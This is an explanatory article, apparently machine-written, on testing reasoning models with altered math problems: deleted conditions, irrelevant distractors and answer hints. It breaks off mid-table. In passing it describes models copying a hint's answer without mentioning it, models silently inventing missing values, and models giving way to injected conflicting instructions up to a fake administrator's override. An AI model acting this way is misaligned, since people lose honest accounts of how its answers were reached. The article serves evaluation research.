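# Testing reasoning models with missing conditions, distractors and hints

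## What the tests change and what a sound answer looks like

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers a question. Researchers test such models by taking a question with a known answer (the base question), making one change to it (a perturbation), and comparing what the model writes before and after. The change may remove a fact needed for the answer, add irrelevant information, or supply a hint. The tests measure whether a model can handle questions that are less tidy than standard exam questions. They also give some evidence on whether the written steps are closely connected to the answer.

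### Reasoning models and their traces

Most large language models can write out steps if a user asks for them. Researchers have known since 2022 that asking for steps, called chain-of-thought prompting, raises scores on problems that take several steps. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes reasoning models as producing the steps natively, without being asked. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it makes many attempts at a problem, and the training strengthens whatever led to the rewarded attempts. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual reward as a fixed rule that checks the format of the response and the correctness of the answer, to which some developers add a bonus for more or longer steps.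 Such a rule does not check whether the steps are true or whether the answer came from them.

The steps make up the model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which can be very long. Fan and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 used an average of 1,226 tokens (words or pieces of words) on grade-school problems, compared with 212 for GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. Much of the extra length comes from re-checking, trying second approaches and revising statements. Ordinary users often see little of the trace because products such as ChatGPT summarize it or hide parts of it, as Chen and colleagues point out.

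A trace may record how the model arrived at its answer, or it may be a plausible account given when the answer was produced some other way. Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects what actually produced the answer. Researchers disagree about how to measure it and what follows when it is low. The word also has another meaning, which can cause confusion. *GRACE* (2026), a test of reasoning over supplied text, counts a step as faithful if it stays true to that text, regardless of what caused the model to write it.

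### Why one accuracy score is not enough

Benchmarks, the standard question sets on which developers compare models, mostly grade only the final answer. One benchmark problem asks how far James runs in a week if he runs 3 sprints, 3 times a week, and each sprint is 60 meters long. A model can multiply 3 by 3 to get 9 sprints, then multiply by 60 to get 540 meters. It can also multiply 3 by 60 to get 180 meters per session, then multiply by 3. Both methods are valid, and *Progressive Refinement Regulation for Accelerating Diffusion Language Model Decoding* (2026) prints a model solution of each kind. But a model could also reach 540 through two mistakes that cancel, by adding 3 and 3 instead of multiplying them and then getting 9 as the sum. Or it could reproduce the answer from memory if the problem was in its training data, since the problem and its solution have been public since 2021.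 A grader who looks only at the final number gives all four the same mark.

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) noted this weakness in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, when they published the problem set that includes the James problem. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) made the same point about automatic grading of harder mathematics.

How often a correct answer comes with flawed reasoning depends on the model and the graders. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) analyzed 10,734 traces from three small models and found flawed reasoning in 50 to 69 percent of those with correct answers, depending on the model. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested much stronger models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) on very hard physics questions, and had both physicists and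 language models look for the first false step in each solution. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (about 16 percent) contained a false step. The two papers used different problems and graders, so the gap between their figures is a poor measure of progress. Yeadon and colleagues also counted false steps that the answer didn't depend on, so fewer than 24 of those answers may rest on a broken argument.

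One remedy is to read the traces and sort them. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) has labels for a lucky guess (right answer, invalid or irrelevant reasoning), a shortcut that skips necessary steps, and reasoning that seems to have been made up after the answer. But these labels are based only on the text, and a model that has memorized a problem can produce a flawless-looking solution to it. Perturbation instead changes the question. The four routes to 540 give the same result on the base question but may give different results on the changed one.

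### One problem, altered three ways

The altered versions in this table are illustrations. Each differs from the base question by a single deletion or a single added sentence.

| Version | Text | Correct answer | Sound response | Example of an unsound response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base question | James runs 3 sprints, 3 times a week, 60 meters each. How many meters a week? | 540 | Calculate | 360 |
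| Missing condition | James runs 3 sprints, 3 times a week. How many meters a week? | No single answer | Abstain: say that the sprint length is missing, or ask for it | 900, after silently assuming 100-meter sprints |
| Distractor | Base question, plus "His brother runs 45 meters." | 540 | Ignore the 45 | 585, which is 540 plus 45 |
| Answer hint | Base question, plus "His coach says the answer is 360." | 540 | Weigh the hint against the calculation, and report any reliance on it | 360, with no mention of the coach |

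Without the 60 meters, James's total is nine times an unknown length, so the question has no single answer. Fan and colleagues, who use this altered problem as an example, define a missing premise as one whose removal leaves a question that had exactly one answer with none or more than one. The sound response is to abstain, either by saying that the question cannot be answered as posed or by asking for what is missing. They also want the model to do this quickly, without pages of further calculation. A helpful reply might add that the total is "9 times the length of a sprint", provided it makes clear that the length is unknown. The model fails if it assumes a length without saying so. If it answers 540, it has probably remembered the original problem, because the number 60 no longer appears in the question. It could also have guessed, since 60 meters is a standard indoor sprint distance.

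The brother makes no difference to James's total. The model should leave his 45 meters out of the calculation, though it can say in the trace that he is irrelevant. A model that uses 45 in place of 60 gets 405, and one that adds 45 to the total gets 585. Abstaining would also be an error here, even if the brother seems out of place. This is one reason a test of missing conditions needs to include answerable questions. Without them, a model that refused every question would get full marks.

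The coach's 360 comes from adding the two threes and multiplying by 60, a mistake that a careless solver might make without the hint. The arithmetic here is easy, so the model should trust its own calculation over the coach's answer. On a question at the edge of its ability, a model can reasonably rely on a coach or a textbook, but its trace should then say that the hint was there and that the model used it. A model that doesn't use the hint has no reliance to report. If the coach gives the correct answer, 540, the final answer doesn't show whether the model calculated it or copied it.

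Some hints give part of the solution but not the answer. The solution hint "James runs 9 sprints a week" is one example, and a model should check it and then use it. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) sets the same limit in its instructions for writing hints, which allow background knowledge, definitions and methods but not the answer.

### Three changes, different abilities

A habit that helps a model with one change to the question can hurt it with another. Using every number in the text works on the base question but fails when the question also mentions the brother. Being suspicious of anything unusual helps when the 60 meters is missing, but a model that is too suspicious refuses questions that have an answer. Deferring to the person asking is harmless until that person repeats the coach's mistake.

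*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) found that the ranking of four models, all well behind today's best, depended on how the problems were altered. The study turned 100 grade-school problems into 4,473 altered ones, using seven kinds of change. Six kinds should leave the answer the same, and the seventh makes the question unanswerable, so the model should refuse or flag it. On the unaltered problems, OpenAI's o4-mini was the most accurate, at 98 percent, and Microsoft's small phi4-mini the least, at 72 percent. Adding irrelevant sentences hardly affected either model, but gpt-4o-mini dropped from 0.89 on the unaltered problems to 0.68 on a score that gives more weight to heavily altered ones. On the unanswerable questions, phi4-mini beat o4-mini by 0.77 to 0.70 on that same score.

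How well most of the models recognized an unanswerable question depended on why it couldn't be answered. All four flagged missing information at least 92 percent of the time, but three of them flagged an impossible premise at most 8 percent of the time. Golsefid's closest test to the coach added an instruction that conflicts with the problem, ranging from a mild suggestion to a fake administrator's command. Each model fell below 80 percent of its own normal accuracy at some strength of instruction.

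Older models show a similar split. In *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations*, Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher (2025) altered grade-school problems in several ways. GPT-4o gave 62.5 percent fewer correct answers when unrelated documents filled most of the space available for input. Other changes did not lower its score, for example adding a stray instruction to put a color before every adjective, or adding a few harmless details about a woman's fitness routine to a problem about the three-egg omelet she makes every morning. Each result rests on only 56 questions, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

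### Where the base questions come from

Base questions often come from five question sets. GSM8K, which contains the James problem, is a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems by Cobbe and colleagues that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems that Lightman and colleagues picked at random from the test portion of MATH, a set of 12,500 high-school competition problems introduced in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021). AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a selective competition. Its 2025 edition had two papers of 15 problems each, according to *USA* (2026), and its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025). MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), has 15,908 multiple-choice questions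 on 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts scored 65 percent on it and skilled non-experts with web access scored 34 percent, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Many researchers use only its hardest 198 questions, known as GPQA Diamond.

The format of a question set affects how researchers can use it. A word problem has separate conditions that they can delete. In a multiple-choice question, a hint can name a letter, and random guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time. An old set can still supply base questions after it becomes too easy to separate the best models. Yeadon and colleagues describe MMLU as largely saturated in this sense. If a model reliably answers the original question but fails when one sentence is added, lack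 of knowledge is an unlikely explanation.

### What to compare before and after

A researcher who has responses to both versions can ask whether the answer changed, whether the trace changed, and whether the trace shows why. Studies differ in how many of these questions they address, and answering one does not answer the others.

Accuracy figures measure only whether the final answer is correct. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), 38 models took a graduate economics exam. An irrelevant passage lowered accuracy about as much for models that reason by default as for models with no reasoning mode, so writing out steps gave no detectable protection. The figures don't show whether the models used the passage in their calculations or went wrong in some other way.

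The trace can change even when the answer does not. A model might spend three paragraphs on James's brother, decide that he does not matter, and still answer 540. The accuracy score would be the same, though the model used more time and computing power because of the distractor. A trace can also be better than the final answer. Most of the reasoning models that Fan and colleagues examined in early 2025 wrote within their first few steps that the question might be unanswerable, but then usually answered it anyway.

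Whether the trace shows why the answer changed is the hardest of these to establish. Suppose a model is given the coach's figure of 360 and writes that 3 plus 3 makes 6 sprints, that 6 times 60 makes 360, and that the answer is therefore 360. The trace contains an arithmetic slip that seems to explain the new answer, and it never mentions the coach. Someone who read only this trace would conclude that the model is bad at word problems. But if the same model consistently gives 540 without the coach's remark, the remark caused the change.

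## How altered questions are built, checked and scored

That inference holds only if the altered question differs from the base question in the one way the researcher intended, and often it doesn't. If the added sentence had also changed how many sprints James runs, the grader would mark the new correct answer wrong. *RePro* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists what a rewritten problem needs for its score to be meaningful: the text must give enough unambiguous information, the situation must be possible, and the stored answer (the reference answer) must be correct. Tests of missing conditions break the first requirement on purpose, which makes them harder to check because there is no correct number to compare with.

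### Templates

A template is a question with blanks for its names and numbers, plus a formula for the answer. The James problem would become "[Name] runs [a] sprints, [b] times a week, [c] meters each", with the answer a × b × c, and a program could fill the blanks to make any number of versions. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made 100 templates from GSM8K problems and drew 50 versions of each. They set a range of values for every blank, with conditions such as divisibility so that the answer is a whole number. A program confirmed that the original numbers met the conditions and gave the original answer, and the researchers read 10 random versions of each template. After testing the models, they reviewed any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly, since a question that nearly every model gets wrong may have a faulty answer key.

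A template can have correct arithmetic and still produce absurd questions. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) includes one about remoras, small fish that cling to larger animals. The solver must find the remoras' combined length as a percentage of the host's. The template picks a ratio of 4, 5, 10, 20 or 25, multiplies the remoras' combined length by it to get the host's length, and gives 100 divided by the ratio as the answer. The answer is always correct, but the template's ranges allow a dolphin 15,750 feet long. Only five answers are possible, so a guess has a fair chance of being right.

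Shifts in the size of the numbers are harder to notice. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to keep their number ranges close to the originals and judged that they had succeeded. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, compared the integers in the original and template versions and found that the template versions tend to contain larger ones, with a gap of up to 12 percentage points between the cumulative distributions. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder without changing the reasoning steps. In eight small, older models, accuracy differed between the template versions and the originals by more than chance would explain. When Długosz and colleagues accounted for the size of the numbers, the evidence of a difference disappeared in four of the eight.

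### Deletions

A rule that deletes a number from a problem may remove one that isn't needed to solve it. In one GSM8K problem, Mike plays ping pong for 40 minutes, scoring 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25 percent more in the second 20, for a total of 9. The problem can still be solved without the 40 minutes. *GSM-Plus* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024) instead removes the 25 percent and says only that he scores "more points" in the second half, so his total could be 9, 50 or many other numbers.

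A deletion has worked if two values for the missing quantity both fit the remaining text but lead to different answers. Sprints of 60 and 100 meters give James totals of 540 and 900, so the sprint length was essential. Fan and colleagues used a program to remove one number at random from GSM8K questions that had two or three, then had people discard the questions that could still be solved, which left 582. They found no workable rule for MATH-500, so they read all 500 problems and chose 58 to alter by hand. They also made 300 questions by attaching one problem's question to another problem's story. For example, a story about a boy's cookies ends by asking how many pencils "she" has. Such a mismatch is much easier to spot than a missing sprint length, so a high abstention rate on these questions is weaker evidence of careful reading.

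*VCSearch* (2024) describes a fully automatic method. A language model splits a problem into quantities and constraints and replaces one number with indefinite words, and then two language models verify that the result has no valid solution. The indefinite words keep the sentence readable but may also draw attention to the gap. A question is dropped if the checking models miss its gap, so the remaining questions will tend to have gaps that language models can detect.

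Formal puzzles allow a firmer check. For the logic puzzles in *QuestBench* (2025), a program searches backwards for the sets of facts that would make a target statement true or false. It then withholds a fact that the outcome depends on and checks that the answer can no longer be determined. This works because each puzzle starts out as a list of formal constraints, whereas someone has to translate an ordinary word problem into that form first.

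### Sentences written by a language model

For the GSM-Plus set, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 write eight variations of each of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems, and human annotators corrected 18.85 percent of the variations. About 97 percent of the simple rewordings passed, compared with 88 percent each for questions with a distractor and questions with a missing condition. Only 30 percent passed when GPT-4 had to reverse a problem, so that the old answer became a given and one of the givens became the unknown. The faults included distractors that changed the answer, unrequested edits, and wrong reference answers.

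*Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of a distractor that changes the answer. Betty wants a $100 wallet and has half the money. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give her twice that, so she still needs $5. When asked for an irrelevant condition, the model added that her grandparents later gave her $2 for good grades. Betty now needs only $3, so the correct answer no longer matches the reference answer of $5.

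The checking procedure caught this distractor. After a language model writes a distractor, it is checked with further prompts to see whether it introduces a new quantity, makes the problem harder and fits the story. A rejected sentence goes back for rewriting, along with the reasons. But GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model that is weak by current standards, does all of the checking. In one of the printed rejections, it objects to a three-digit serial number in a lottery problem that contains no such number.

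Yang and colleagues treat a large fall in accuracy, from 62 to 40 percent for the small model Llama2-7B, as a sign that their distractors are good. Any undetected problems like Betty's would also lower accuracy, so the fall alone can't show that the distractors are good.

*DAGGER* (2026) used closer supervision. The model could only propose sentences and their positions, so it could not reword the original problem. GPT-4.1 then checked that the answer was unchanged, and a mathematically trained native speaker of Bangla, the language of the problems, reviewed each one.

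Zhou and colleagues measured how often automatic methods of altering problems produce wrong reference answers. On GSM8K, the reference answers were correct 87 and 89 percent of the time for two methods that use a model to rewrite problems, and 95 percent of the time for a template method. On the harder MATH problems, the figures were 80, 81 and 87 percent. These errors make small drops in score hard to interpret. Even a perfect solver would score only about 87 percent on the GSM8K set with the most errors, and the missing 13 points would look like fragility.

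Zhou and colleagues keep a rewritten problem only if a computer can prove its answer. One language model rewrites the problem, a second translates it into Lean (a language for machine-checked proofs), and a third searches for a proof, which Lean then verifies. The method produced usable versions of 88 percent of the GSM8K problems but only 59 percent of the MATH problems. Failures were more common on harder problems, so the surviving set is easier than the original. The proof also covers only the Lean version, so they use a language model to judge whether that version matches the English, and it must approve the match three times. They also checked 2,400 rewritten problems from all the methods by hand, and the human judgments agreed with the automatic ones.

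### Reading the answers

Researchers usually score numerical answers by pattern matching. Długosz and colleagues, following the GSM-Symbolic procedure, look for a set phrase followed by a number. If that pattern is missing, they take the last number in the response. A reply without the phrase that ends "so 540 meters, over 9 sprints" would be scored as 9.

Models word their abstentions in many different ways, so researchers often use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's responses. Fan and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge, from the last two paragraphs of each response, whether the tested model had said that information was missing. A response that points out the gap early but ends with two paragraphs based on an assumed value, such as "if each sprint were 60 meters", might be graded as an answer.

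Li and colleagues measure the effect of an alteration with a performance drop rate, which is 1 minus the ratio of accuracy on altered questions to accuracy on base questions. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 93.25 percent on base questions to 85.58 percent on altered ones, a drop rate of 8.2 percent. They also count how often a model solves both the base question and its altered version. GPT-4 did so for 81.5 percent of pairs, which is lower than either accuracy figure because it solved some altered questions whose base versions it failed.

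### A full example: seven families, five levels

Golsefid's August 2026 study combines most of these steps. It starts from the same 100 problems as GSM-Symbolic but alters the original texts instead of filling templates. The changes fall into seven families, each with five levels. Six families preserve the answer. They reword the problem, add typing errors, change the layout, insert irrelevant sentences, pad the text with inessential material, or append a conflicting instruction. The seventh, Knowledge Boundary, consists of unanswerable questions.

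A language model wrote the candidates, with several attempts at each level. Each candidate then had to pass a series of checks, which Golsefid calls validity gates:

- For the six families that preserve the answer, a structural check confirms that the numbers needed for the answer are still there.
- For rewording, typing errors, irrelevant sentences and padding, a language model checks that the new text still entails the original.
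- A judge model checks the purpose of the change, for example that an inserted sentence is irrelevant or that an added instruction really conflicts with the problem.
- For Knowledge Boundary, a judge model confirms that the question has become unanswerable.

Of 5,673 candidates, 4,473 passed. The families ended up uneven, from 818 layout changes down to 389 unanswerable questions.

Some gates are stronger than others. Betty's extra $2 would probably pass the first two, because the altered text keeps every original number and sentence. Only the judge's assessment of relevance would stop it. For conflicting instructions, the judge is the only check on meaning. Golsefid lists possible judge errors as a limitation and recommends comparing a sample with human annotations.

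### Requested and measured severity

A generator asked for a drastic rewording may produce a mild one, so Golsefid records the measured severity of each candidate rather than the severity requested. A candidate requested at level 3 but measured at level 2 counts as level 2. Otherwise, a model could appear to withstand heavy rewording when the rewording was mild.

For five families the measure is the share of the text that changed:

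score = 1 − 2M / T

M is the number of matching characters, and T is the combined length of the two texts. The base question about James has 77 characters. The added sentence "His brother runs 45 meters." and the space before it have 28, so M is 77, T is 182, and the score is 0.15. Each family has its own bands for turning scores into levels, so level 3 in one family is not equivalent to level 3 in another.

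Levels mean something different in the other two families. The level of a conflicting instruction depends on its strongest wording: a mild suggestion, a hint to use the wrong operation, an explicit "ignore", a command that claims authority, or a supposed administrator's override. The levels of Knowledge Boundary are five types of unanswerable question, in order: missing information, fabricated evidence, a value nobody can know yet, an invented entity, and an impossible premise.

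### Accuracy, Stability and Collapse Point

Each response gets a correctness value, sim. For the six families that preserve the answer, it is 1 if the number is within 0.1 percent of the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For unanswerable questions, a judge model gives 1 for a clear refusal or flag, 0.75 for expressing uncertainty, 0.25 for a reply that neither answers nor notes the problem, and 0 for a confident answer. With n tests, the two averages are:

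Accuracy = Σ sim / n

Stability = Σ (sim × score) / Σ score

Stability gives more weight to tests in which more of the text changed. Suppose a model answers correctly after a small change (0.1) but incorrectly after a large one (0.5). Its Accuracy is 0.5, and its Stability is (1 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.5) / (0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17. If the results were reversed, Accuracy would still be 0.5 but Stability would be 0.83.

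The Collapse Point is the lowest level at which a model's accuracy falls below 80 percent of its own accuracy on the unaltered problems:

Collapse Point = the smallest k for which acc(level k) < 0.80 × acc(unaltered)

The threshold is 78 percent for o4-mini, which solved 98 percent of the unaltered problems, and 58 percent for phi4-mini, which solved 72 percent of them. A score of 70 percent therefore counts as a collapse for o4-mini but not for phi4-mini.

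### What happened to the four models

The table shows each model's Stability, with its Collapse Point in brackets if it has one. The first row shows accuracy on the unaltered problems.

| Family | o4-mini | gemini-2.5-flash | gpt-4o-mini | phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered problems | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Rewording | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Typing errors | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.47 (level 2) |
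| Layout | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.68 (level 1) | 0.73 |
| Padding | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.65 (level 3) | 0.78 |
| Conflicting instructions | 0.87 (level 5) | 0.74 (level 5) | 0.69 (level 2) | 0.56 (level 4) |
| Unanswerable questions | 0.70 (level 3) | 0.66 (level 3) | 0.71 (level 3) | 0.77 (level 5) |

Three of the four models withstood irrelevant sentences at every level, while gpt-4o-mini collapsed at the mildest. For phi4-mini the difficulty was typing errors.

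The strength of the conflicting instruction needed to make a model collapse varied widely. A hint to use the wrong operation was enough for gpt-4o-mini, while o4-mini and gemini-2.5-flash collapsed only under the fake administrator's override. These failures partly reflect obedience, because a model that follows an instruction to ignore the problem may still be able to solve it.

The models recognized unanswerable questions most often when information was missing and least often when the premise was impossible. In between, they recognized 78 to 90 percent of questions with fabricated evidence, 36 to 74 percent of those about values nobody can know yet, and 33 to 67 percent of those with invented entities. The model phi4-mini did best on impossible premises, at 47 percent. The other three models usually did the arithmetic and returned a number.

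For this family only, Golsefid warned the models that a question might have a false premise, an impossible scenario or missing information, and told them to explain the problem instead of inventing an answer. The models still calculated answers from impossible premises, which is more striking given the warning. The warning also makes their high scores on missing information less impressive, since ordinary users rarely give one.

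### How far the results reach

Four models are too few to show how these weaknesses change with capability, and grade-school problems show little about what happens when the base question is difficult. There are also only 389 unanswerable questions, fewer than 80 per type on average.

Outside the Knowledge Boundary family, Golsefid prompted three models to return only the answer in a fixed format and phi4-mini to write out its steps, so differences between phi4-mini and the others may partly come from the prompt. The study scores only responses, so it can't show whether an irrelevant sentence changed o4-mini's reasoning when the model still answered correctly. For unanswerable questions, gpt-4o-mini graded the responses, including its own.

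Measuring severity by changed characters is reproducible and easy to compute, but it does not account for meaning. Adding James's brother scores 0.15 even though the answer stays 540, while deleting ", 60 meters each" scores only 0.12 even though it makes the question unanswerable. Stability uses the same weights in the Knowledge Boundary family, so a short deletion like this counts less there than a long passage of fabricated evidence, even if the deletion is harder to notice.

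## Removing a condition the answer depends on

Without its sprint length, the James problem has no single answer. Fan and colleagues put this condition into symbols in April 2025. Let P be the premises of a problem, Q the question, and F(P, Q) the set of answers to Q that follow logically from P. Removing one premise leaves a smaller set of premises, P′. The result is a missing-premise problem if

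|F(P, Q)| = 1 and |F(P′, Q)| ≠ 1

The bars denote the number of answers in the set. For the James problem, this number is one before the deletion and zero after, since the shortened text doesn't give enough information to calculate a numerical total. The total can still be expressed as "nine times the sprint length", but the definition leaves unclear whether this expression counts as an answer.

Fan and colleagues claimed that reasoning models handle questions with a missing condition badly, writing far more than they do on intact questions and rarely abstaining. The researchers called this MiP-Overthinking, where MiP stands for missing premise. They also claimed that models without special training for reasoning do much better. Their results support the claim about length more firmly than the claim about abstention.

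### Obvious gaps and hidden ones

The test used four question sets. For the first, a program generated 50 formulas, such as ln(a + b), each with at least one undefined variable, and asked for their values. The second pairs 300 stories from SVAMP, a set of 1,000 elementary-school word problems, with questions that don't match them. For the other two, Fan and colleagues deleted a premise from each of 582 GSM8K questions and 58 MATH-500 questions. Only these two sets have an original version of each question, so only they allow a comparison of the same problem with and without the deleted premise.

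Formulas with missing definitions should be among the easiest questions to reject. One example is to find the value of ((γ)) + Ξ. Gemini 1.5 explained in a few paragraphs that the expression lacks necessary definitions. The open reasoning model s1.1-32B wrote more than 70 paragraphs and considered alphabet positions and a programming language. It answered 63 because γ and Ξ stand for 3 and 60 in Greek numerals.

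Scoring on this set is strict because the judge model was told to count a formula with variables as an answer. A model that returned only ln(a + b) would therefore fail, even though its reply is true.

### Length and abstention

The table shows results for eleven of the twelve models on the two question sets made by deleting a condition. Lengths are average tokens per response on GSM8K questions, and the last two columns give the share of altered questions on which the model abstained.

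| Model | Length, intact | Length, altered | Abstained, GSM8K | Abstained, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning models** | | | | |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% | 30.8% |
| o1-mini | 449 | 762 | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% | 5.8% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% | 3.8% |
| s1.1-32B | 1,896 | 5,024 | 16.0% | 15.4% |
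| **Other models** | | | | |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5% | 5.8% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 148 | 131 | 53.8% | 38.5% |
| Phi-3-medium | 216 | 210 | 47.8% | 23.1% |
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 246 | 219 | 44.0% | 15.4% |

On GSM8K, every reasoning model wrote more after the deletion, from 1.7 times as much (o1-mini) to 4.4 times (R1-Distill-Qwen-32B), and every other model wrote slightly less. The exact multiples are less certain. Fan and colleagues report identical response lengths on the intact questions for s1.1-32B and for the twelfth model, QwQ-32B, on both sets, which looks like a copying error. They also had the open models always choose the most probable next token. DeepSeek advises against that setting for R1 because it can cause endless repetition, so it may have lengthened some of the traces.

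The contrast in abstention is weaker. Five of the six reasoning models abstained less on GSM8K than every model without reasoning training, but the sixth, o1, abstained more than any other model. On the MATH-500 deletions, o1 and o1-mini both abstained more than four of the five models without reasoning training. Gemini 1.5, second only to o1 on GSM8K, abstained on 5.8 percent of the MATH-500 deletions and 20 percent of the formulas, while o1 abstained on 78 percent of the formulas. Fan and colleagues mention o1 as an exception but still conclude that models not trained for reasoning are more robust. Those models missed roughly half the gaps in grade-school problems, so even they were not very robust.

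Models trained for long reasoning abstained less than ordinary models from the same family or developer in some comparisons but not in others. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by training a Qwen2.5 model on R1's responses. It abstained on 24.6 percent of the GSM8K problems with a condition deleted, while the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B abstained on 44.0 percent. But OpenAI's reasoning model o1 abstained more than GPT-4o.

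The MATH-500 figures call for some caution because one response changes a rate by about two points, and the printed percentages fit 52 questions, not 58. Gemma-2, the best model on that set, also abstained on 11.5 percent of the intact problems, so part of its lead may come from refusing more often in general. In the figures Fan and colleagues give for GSM8K, models wrongly refused at most 1.4 percent of intact problems.

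### What fills the extra pages

In one GSM8K problem with the discount deleted, Kyle pays $19.50 for the previous year's best-selling book, and the model has to find the original price. GPT-4o replied that it needed the discount and offered to finish the calculation. R1 noted early in its trace that the problem gives no discount. The trace then raised the possibilities that the price included sales tax, that an earlier question had stated the discount, and that this was a trick question. It returned to the wording several times before R1 assumed a 25 percent discount and answered $26.

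Fan and colleagues sorted passages from a similar trace into five kinds: rereading the question, recalling background knowledge, proposing an assumption, doubting the previous steps, and pausing to check. They also counted certain words in R1's responses to GSM8K questions. When a condition was deleted, "alternatively" rose from 1.7 to 16.9 uses per response, and "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" together rose from 4.3 to 44.7. "Check" rose only from 2.5 to 3.8, proportionally less than response length. Most of the additional text seems to be guesswork about what the question meant.

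Steps within the same s1.1-32B response were also slightly more similar in meaning on altered questions, with an average similarity of 0.50, compared with 0.45 on intact ones, on a scale where 1 means the same. This modestly supports the idea that the model repeats itself more on altered questions. However, the comparison included only responses with more than 50 steps. s1.1-32B averaged 29 steps on intact questions, so the intact responses in the comparison were unusually long.

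### Early doubt that changes nothing

R1's remark about the missing discount was typical. To measure how often such doubt appears, Fan and colleagues split the traces of four open reasoning models into steps at blank lines. They then asked GPT-4o whether each step expressed doubt that the question could be answered from the information given. GPT-4o's judgments varied between runs, so they repeated the process three times.

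On the GSM8K deletions, 95.5 percent of R1's traces contained such a doubt, and the first one came at about the second step on average. The figure was 99.6 percent for QwQ-32B and 100 percent for s1.1-32B, and their first doubts also came near the second step. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had the lowest figure, 83.3 percent, and its first doubt came around the fourth step. R1 abstained on only 16.5 percent of these questions, so in most cases it expressed the doubt and answered anyway.

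Fan and colleagues report no such rates for intact questions, which leaves a gap in the argument. Reasoning models often produce text questioning whether they have understood a problem. If R1 also wrote "does this depend on something else?" on half of all solvable problems, the 95.5 percent would be much less impressive. The question about Kyle's book avoids this difficulty because the trace specifies exactly which fact is missing.

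Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found similar timing in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. They had a judge model mark every sentence that mentions missing information. In the open reasoning models they tested, the first such sentence came within roughly the first quarter of the trace. They argue that the rest of the trace may be redundant.

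### Where the habit comes from

Fan and colleagues suspect that the usual training reward teaches a model to keep writing, because it sets no firm limit on length. They suspect other models then pick up the habit by training on the first model's responses.

They tested only the second step. They took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model without reasoning training, and trained it further on just 50 of R1's responses to the unsolvable formulas. It then wrote longer responses to all GSM8K questions, especially those with a missing premise, although a missing premise had not lengthened its responses before this training. It also abstained less. But R1 had abstained on only 6 percent of the unsolvable formulas, so nearly all the examples showed a model answering a question it should have rejected. A comparison with training on 50 of R1's responses to solvable problems would have shown whether the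 long style alone causes these problems.

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the reward more directly in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*. They used reinforcement learning to train three models on answerable problems only, rewarding correct final answers. They scored the models before and after on 274 missing-premise questions, giving 100 points for asking for the missing fact and 0 for silently making it up. Qwen3-8B fell from 22.81 to 8.66 and Qwen3-14B from 29.20 to 5.29. Llama-3.1-8B rose slightly, from 3.28 to 6.18, but its starting score was too low to fall much. The Qwen models had first received supervised training on data built for the project, and part of their fall may come from losing what they had just learned.

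Tsvilodub and colleagues compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions from the same families. All the reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering, and the difference was larger than in the ordinary versions. Overall, the ordinary versions did better on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, mainly because of four of the six pairs. Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute the larger difference in reasoning models to reasoning training, but it would also grow if that training improved answers and left abstention unchanged.

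The same study also tested 83 people, who judged whether each question was answerable and then either solved it or explained what was missing. They spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. They were less accurate at spotting unanswerable math problems than at recognizing solvable ones, so people don't always notice missing conditions either.

### When the missing number comes back

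R1's guess about Kyle's book matches the original GSM8K problem, where the discount is 25 percent and the answer is $26. R1 may have picked 25 percent because it is a common discount, which is the reason given in its answer. It may also have memorized the problem during training.

Yu, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Reasoning Robustness in Large Language Models*, tried to measure this kind of completion. Their benchmark, Math-RoB, includes several variants of the same algebra question:

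| Variant | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
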